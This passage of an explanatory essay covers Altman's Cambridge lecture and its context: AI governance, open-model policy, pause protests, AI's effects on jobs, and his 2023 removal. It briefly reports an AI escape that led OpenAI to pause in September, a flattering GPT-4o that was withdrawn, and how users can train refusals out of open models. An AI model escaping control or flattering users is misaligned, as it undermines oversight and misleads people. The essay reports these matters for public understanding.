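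Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's position also contains a conflict. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), summarising a report by The Information, describes an October staff meeting at which Altman discussed how to govern superintelligence. He leaned towards an IAEA-style body and rejected letting one company get far enough ahead to stop the rest. Yet he also told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for others to agree. The September pause suggests that OpenAI will sometimes stop anyway, at least briefly after a serious failure.

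As of December 2026, no international body can inspect an AI company or order it to stop. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments in 2025, but neither has these powers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan an industry standards body for late 2026 or early 2027, and Huxiu reports that they still disagree about whether it should test models itself.

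On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree a framework with independent oversight by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that he is stepping down after a decade, so he will have to leave that work to a successor.

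### Andrew Ng and the fear of extinction

In his remarks on open models, Altman was responding to an interview that Andrew Ng had given the Australian Financial Review days earlier. Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, had taught Altman at Stanford. He did not believe that AI could wipe out humanity. He said large technology companies were using that fear to win rules that would stifle newcomers, as Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Sam Altman debacle reflects a wider debate over AI safety* recounts.

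Ng particularly objected to licensing, which Altman had proposed to the Senate that May. A company with thousands of staff can pay for lawyers and audits and wait months for a licence. A university group or a few volunteers who publish a model for free usually can't, and they also can't control how others use it afterwards. A licensing rule could therefore remove the large companies' cheapest competition without mentioning open source.

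At Cambridge he replied that open source was "good and important" but that he respectfully disagreed that "we should just instantly open source every model we train". This doesn't really answer Ng, who was objecting to laws that would burden people who choose to publish their models. One can oppose those laws without thinking that OpenAI must publish its own models. Altman came closer to answering Ng on 16 November, when he said he did not want regulators to go after start-ups or open-source models, or to give companies like OpenAI "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the firms they govern.

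Ng's case has a gap, because a company may exaggerate a real danger for profit. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of deep learning, had signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI, and neither was selling a chatbot. But Ng's point about small developers holds even if they are right, because a rule can address a real danger and still protect the companies that can afford to comply.

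In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever accepts that open models keep power from concentrating in the companies that build AI, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to open powerful future models. Altman had given one reason in May 2023, warning that users could remove an open model's guardrails. But Sutskever also says that AI's current capability is not that high. If so, safety was a rather weak reason to keep the models of 2023 closed. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI had cited competition as well as safety as reasons for withholding details about the model.

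### OpenAI opens two models

Competition also helped change the policy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1. Within two weeks Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a new open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that a new strategy was not the company's top priority.

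On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2. Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, explaining that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (weights are a model's trained parameters). OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o because the model ran on its own servers, but it can't withdraw weights that other people have downloaded.

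Checking whether an open model refuses dangerous requests is a weak test of its safety, because anyone with some skill can train the refusals away. OpenAI's researchers therefore acted as an attacker might. They trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then measured the result. It stayed below the level that OpenAI's safety rules class as "high" risk, and below o3, a closed model that OpenAI was already selling. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI had also filtered some dangerous chemical and biological material out of the training data, and outside experts reviewed the method.

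These tests are a good example of the precaution Altman had asked for at Cambridge, and they suggest that it can be compatible with openness. But the researchers could use only the techniques of 2025, while outsiders can keep improving the released model for years. Comparing each new model with existing open ones also allows the accepted level of danger to rise over time, because small increases between releases can add up to a large one.

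OpenAI's public position is now much closer to Ng's. Lehane writes that safety rules for the most advanced models should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and wants them to apply to a handful of rich laboratories. But he also expects open models to keep approaching today's frontier and become widely available. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* warns against a world in which any malicious individual can easily harm millions of people. If Lehane is right about the trend, exempting small developers will work only while their models stay well behind the most advanced ones. Keeping the best models closed would mostly give people time to repair software and prepare for biological threats before others can download equally capable models.

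## The protest, the press coverage and Altman's removal

Ng and Altman disagreed about who should be able to download advanced models, but the protesters at Cambridge objected to the technology itself. Telegraph.ng reports that they disrupted the speech and hung signs above Altman, warning that AI "threatens democracy and humanity".

Whoever hung the signs must have been inside the building, most likely in the gallery overlooking the Union's chamber. Others may have demonstrated outside, as students had at Altman's talks in May, but the report describes only the signs. It doesn't name a group or give the number of participants.

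PauseAI, a group that began in 2023 and wants a halt to work on the most powerful models, probably had no part in the Cambridge protest. PauseAI (2023) announced a protest at Bletchley Park for the same day, and the group's list of past protests includes Bletchley but not Cambridge, even though it also includes events that other people organised.

### What protesters had told Altman in May

The students who picketed Altman's British talks that May left a much fuller record of their reasons. On 24 May 2023 he spoke at University College London (UCL), in a 985-seat hall. Fortune describes half a dozen young men outside with signs, one of whom used a megaphone to accuse Altman of having a Messiah complex. Inside, admirers crowded around him for selfies.

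*Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause* (Vincent, 2023) quotes Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student of existential risk, who thought OpenAI should stop whether or not Altman was really building general intelligence. Futerman said that if Altman was selling "a grift", the systems he was hyping already did enough harm to justify stopping them, and that if the technology was real, the dangers were "far, far, far bigger".

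The argument is weaker if Altman was exaggerating the danger. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gave Vincent examples of existing harms, such as faulty predictive policing and biased facial recognition. Governments can ban those uses without stopping work on language models. But Altman could not easily dismiss the possibility that the danger was real, because he agreed that AGI might be catastrophic. Within a week he had signed the same extinction warning as Hinton and Bengio.

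Alistair Stewart, a UCL master's student who helped organise the protest, wanted a pause on any system more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had "solved alignment". He cited a survey in which 48 per cent of AI experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly grave. That figure appears to come from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Only about 17 per cent of the researchers it contacted replied, and their median estimate of that chance was 5 per cent. Stewart's main argument, that there was "too much uncertainty" to leave things to chance, did not depend on the higher figure.

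Altman came out to talk to the protesters, and Stewart left the conversation "slightly more worried than I was before". Business Insider's *Sam Altman debated the safety of AI with an Oxford University student* (2023), which retells a Guardian report, describes a similar exchange after a speech to an Oxford business society. A student asked why anyone should take the risk if AGI could be so dangerous. Altman agreed that a race was bad but said safety could come only through "capability progress", meaning researchers must build stronger systems to learn how they work.

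The same reasoning lies behind iterative deployment. If it is right, a pause could defeat its own purpose, because researchers would spend it studying systems too weak to reveal what they need to know. Stewart didn't explain how anyone could show that alignment was solved for systems that did not yet exist. But nobody understood the inner workings of GPT-4, so researchers would still have had plenty to study during a pause.

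### Whether anyone could stop

According to Telegraph.ng, Altman said at Cambridge that stopping AI development would be unfeasible and that, given its advantages, people should not want to stop it.

PauseAI accepted that day that companies were "locked in a race", but asked them to support a pause in principle to show that they would prefer not to build the technology "if it was a viable option". Altman said he wouldn't want to stop, rather than that he regretted being unable to.

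Anthropic has since partly tested whether slowing down is feasible. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI's September pause followed an escape, so Anthropic's delay is better evidence that a leading company can slow down by choice.

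Anthropic's training delay probably won't slow AI down much. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, and the delay doesn't bind its rivals. The estimate comes from a model, but it would have to be about ten times too low for the delay to postpone those capabilities by a month.

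This supports Altman if he meant that no single company can stop AI. It is weak evidence about whether an agreement covering every company could, though such an agreement would be far harder to reach and nobody has tried one. Altman's international proposals of 2026 depend on governments being able to restrain development, and a body that could enforce a slowdown would have most of what it needed to enforce a stop.

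Stewart had hoped that protests would push politicians to act. The protests have since grown a great deal. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts a later London protest, which PauseAI helped organise, at about 300 people at its peak. That was far more than a PauseAI protest had drawn the summer before, but still tiny compared with the city's big marches.

### Whether anyone should want to

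Stewart was asking for a pause, which would delay the benefits of AI without cancelling them. Giving up AI for good, however, could mean an enormous loss. At UCL, Altman argued that the costs of intelligence and energy are the two main limits on what people can do, so making both cheap would help the poor more than the rich.

A rough calculation helps locate the disagreement. Suppose safe AI would bring benefits worth b a year for N years, and a catastrophe would destroy them all. If a pause of T years lowers the chance of catastrophe by Δp, it is worth having when

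Δp × N × b > T × b, or Δp > T/N

With a century of benefits at stake, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than one percentage point. The formula leaves out that a catastrophe would also destroy what people already have, which strengthens the case for pausing. But people who die waiting for a cure can't benefit from it later, and a pause could make Δp negative if it let a less careful rival catch up.

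Anyone who shares Stewart's fears and thinks a year of research would help should want the pause. Altman's reply to the Oxford student implies that Δp is close to zero, because safety researchers learn too little without stronger systems. His case for carrying on therefore depends more on how safety research works than on how good AI will be. He has since qualified that view in *Our principles*.

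### Two rounds of press coverage

The press paid little attention to this argument. Reports of the lecture came in two rounds, with different headlines. The Tab and Telegraph.ng drew on people who attended, and both led with older workers losing out to younger colleagues better at using AI. The Telegraph.ng article probably began as a report in Britain's Daily Telegraph, since it uses "58pc" and "Mr Altman", which are that newspaper's house style.

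The second round of press coverage followed the release of the video on 15 November. The Decoder and the Hermiston Herald, which carried a story from the financial site TheStreet, led with Altman's doubts about language models, the remark that had so pleased Marcus. Neither mentioned the protest or the older workers.

The Herald did end with a critic of Altman's fears, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an AI researcher and former White House adviser. He had told TheStreet in September that there was "no science in X risk" (existential risk) and that people should deal with the harms already happening. The Herald did not report that protesters at the lecture had called Altman's technology a threat to humanity.

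The technology press chose the more important remark for anyone following OpenAI, because the company's chief executive had expressed doubt about its main method. The remark about workers is easier to check, though.

### Older workers and younger ones

Altman was right that young people get more use out of AI at work. Workplace Journal's *AI confidence gap risks shutting older workers out of jobs* (2026) cites Ipsos research in which 40 per cent of workers under 35 said AI had saved them time over the past year, against 13 per cent of those aged 50 to 74. Strive Training, which issued the article's warning and has an interest in problems that training might fix, blames the gap more on a lack of confidence than on a lack of skill.

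However, AI can save workers time without helping them outperform their colleagues. In a 2023 study, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average. Novices improved by 34 per cent and the most experienced agents barely improved, apparently because the assistant passed on the best agents' habits. AI therefore helped newcomers catch up with their colleagues but not overtake them, and newcomers to a job aren't necessarily young.

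Age may also help. The University of Sydney (2025) argues that people with decades of experience may have the judgement to use AI without "falling into its traps". A novice who can't tell a good answer from a plausible one may make mistakes faster with AI.

So far, the clearest signs of harm to employment are among the young. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In a 2025 paper using payroll records, they had found that employment of older workers in such jobs was still growing. They suggested that AI replaces what people learn from books more easily than what they learn from experience.

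The evidence from other countries is mixed. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) adds that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain part of the drop.

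These figures don't quite refute Altman. If companies adjust by hiring fewer people instead of laying off staff, young people suffer first, however good they are with AI. An older worker who loses a job could still face the problem Altman described when competing for another.

Altman pictured young workers competing with older colleagues, but they now also have to compete with AI. Fortune (2025) noted that AI may be eclipsing entry-level skills such as research and making presentations. A graduate who uses AI better than the boss can still lose out if the boss uses it instead of hiring a graduate.

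Altman has kept to his view. *’62-Year-Old Doesn’t Want to Go Retrain’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that he was "more worried" about 62-year-olds who don't want to retrain than about recent graduates. In the summer of 2026, he told a gathering of technology interns that four years of university may be more than the world now needs. *Altman says four years of college may be more than the world* (The Next Web, 2026) pointed out that AI was already closing off the entry-level jobs the interns would be looking for.

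### The removal

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it and that it no longer had confidence in him. The day before, he had spoken for the company at a meeting of business leaders, which Mollman described in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit* (2023).

Four directors decided to remove Altman, among them Sutskever and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, helped to mediate. Sutskever soon regretted his part, and Altman was back on 22 November. Fortune (2024) reports that after winning the Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton, who had taught Sutskever, said he was "particularly proud" that one of his students had fired Altman.

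The law firm WilmerHale then reviewed the removal for OpenAI's new board. OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024, but not the full report. According to the summary, the firm found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and concluded that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the removal. The firm also found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary.

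Later accounts describe safety as a larger factor in Altman's removal. In May 2025 The Atlantic published an article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, which Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises. The article describes Altman as "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" shortly before the removal. The board had also found that he had not been open about several matters, including a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review models before release. Sutskever told three directors that he didn't think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI".

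The review and The Atlantic can both be right, because a director might think a model harmless and still object if the chief executive misreported which checks it had passed. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from the joint review. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, he didn't know where Altman had got that idea. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November, five days after Altman described its safety checks to the students at Cambridge.

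Sutskever confirmed in October 2025, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked all of it with the other people involved.

One dispute related to the protesters' complaint about a race. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, and contrasted this with the rush that followed ChatGPT's release. Altman complained to her that the paper damaged OpenAI, according to The New York Times.

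There is no evidence that anything Altman said at Cambridge led to his removal. Neither the board's statement nor the summary of the review gives the lecture as a reason, and Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.
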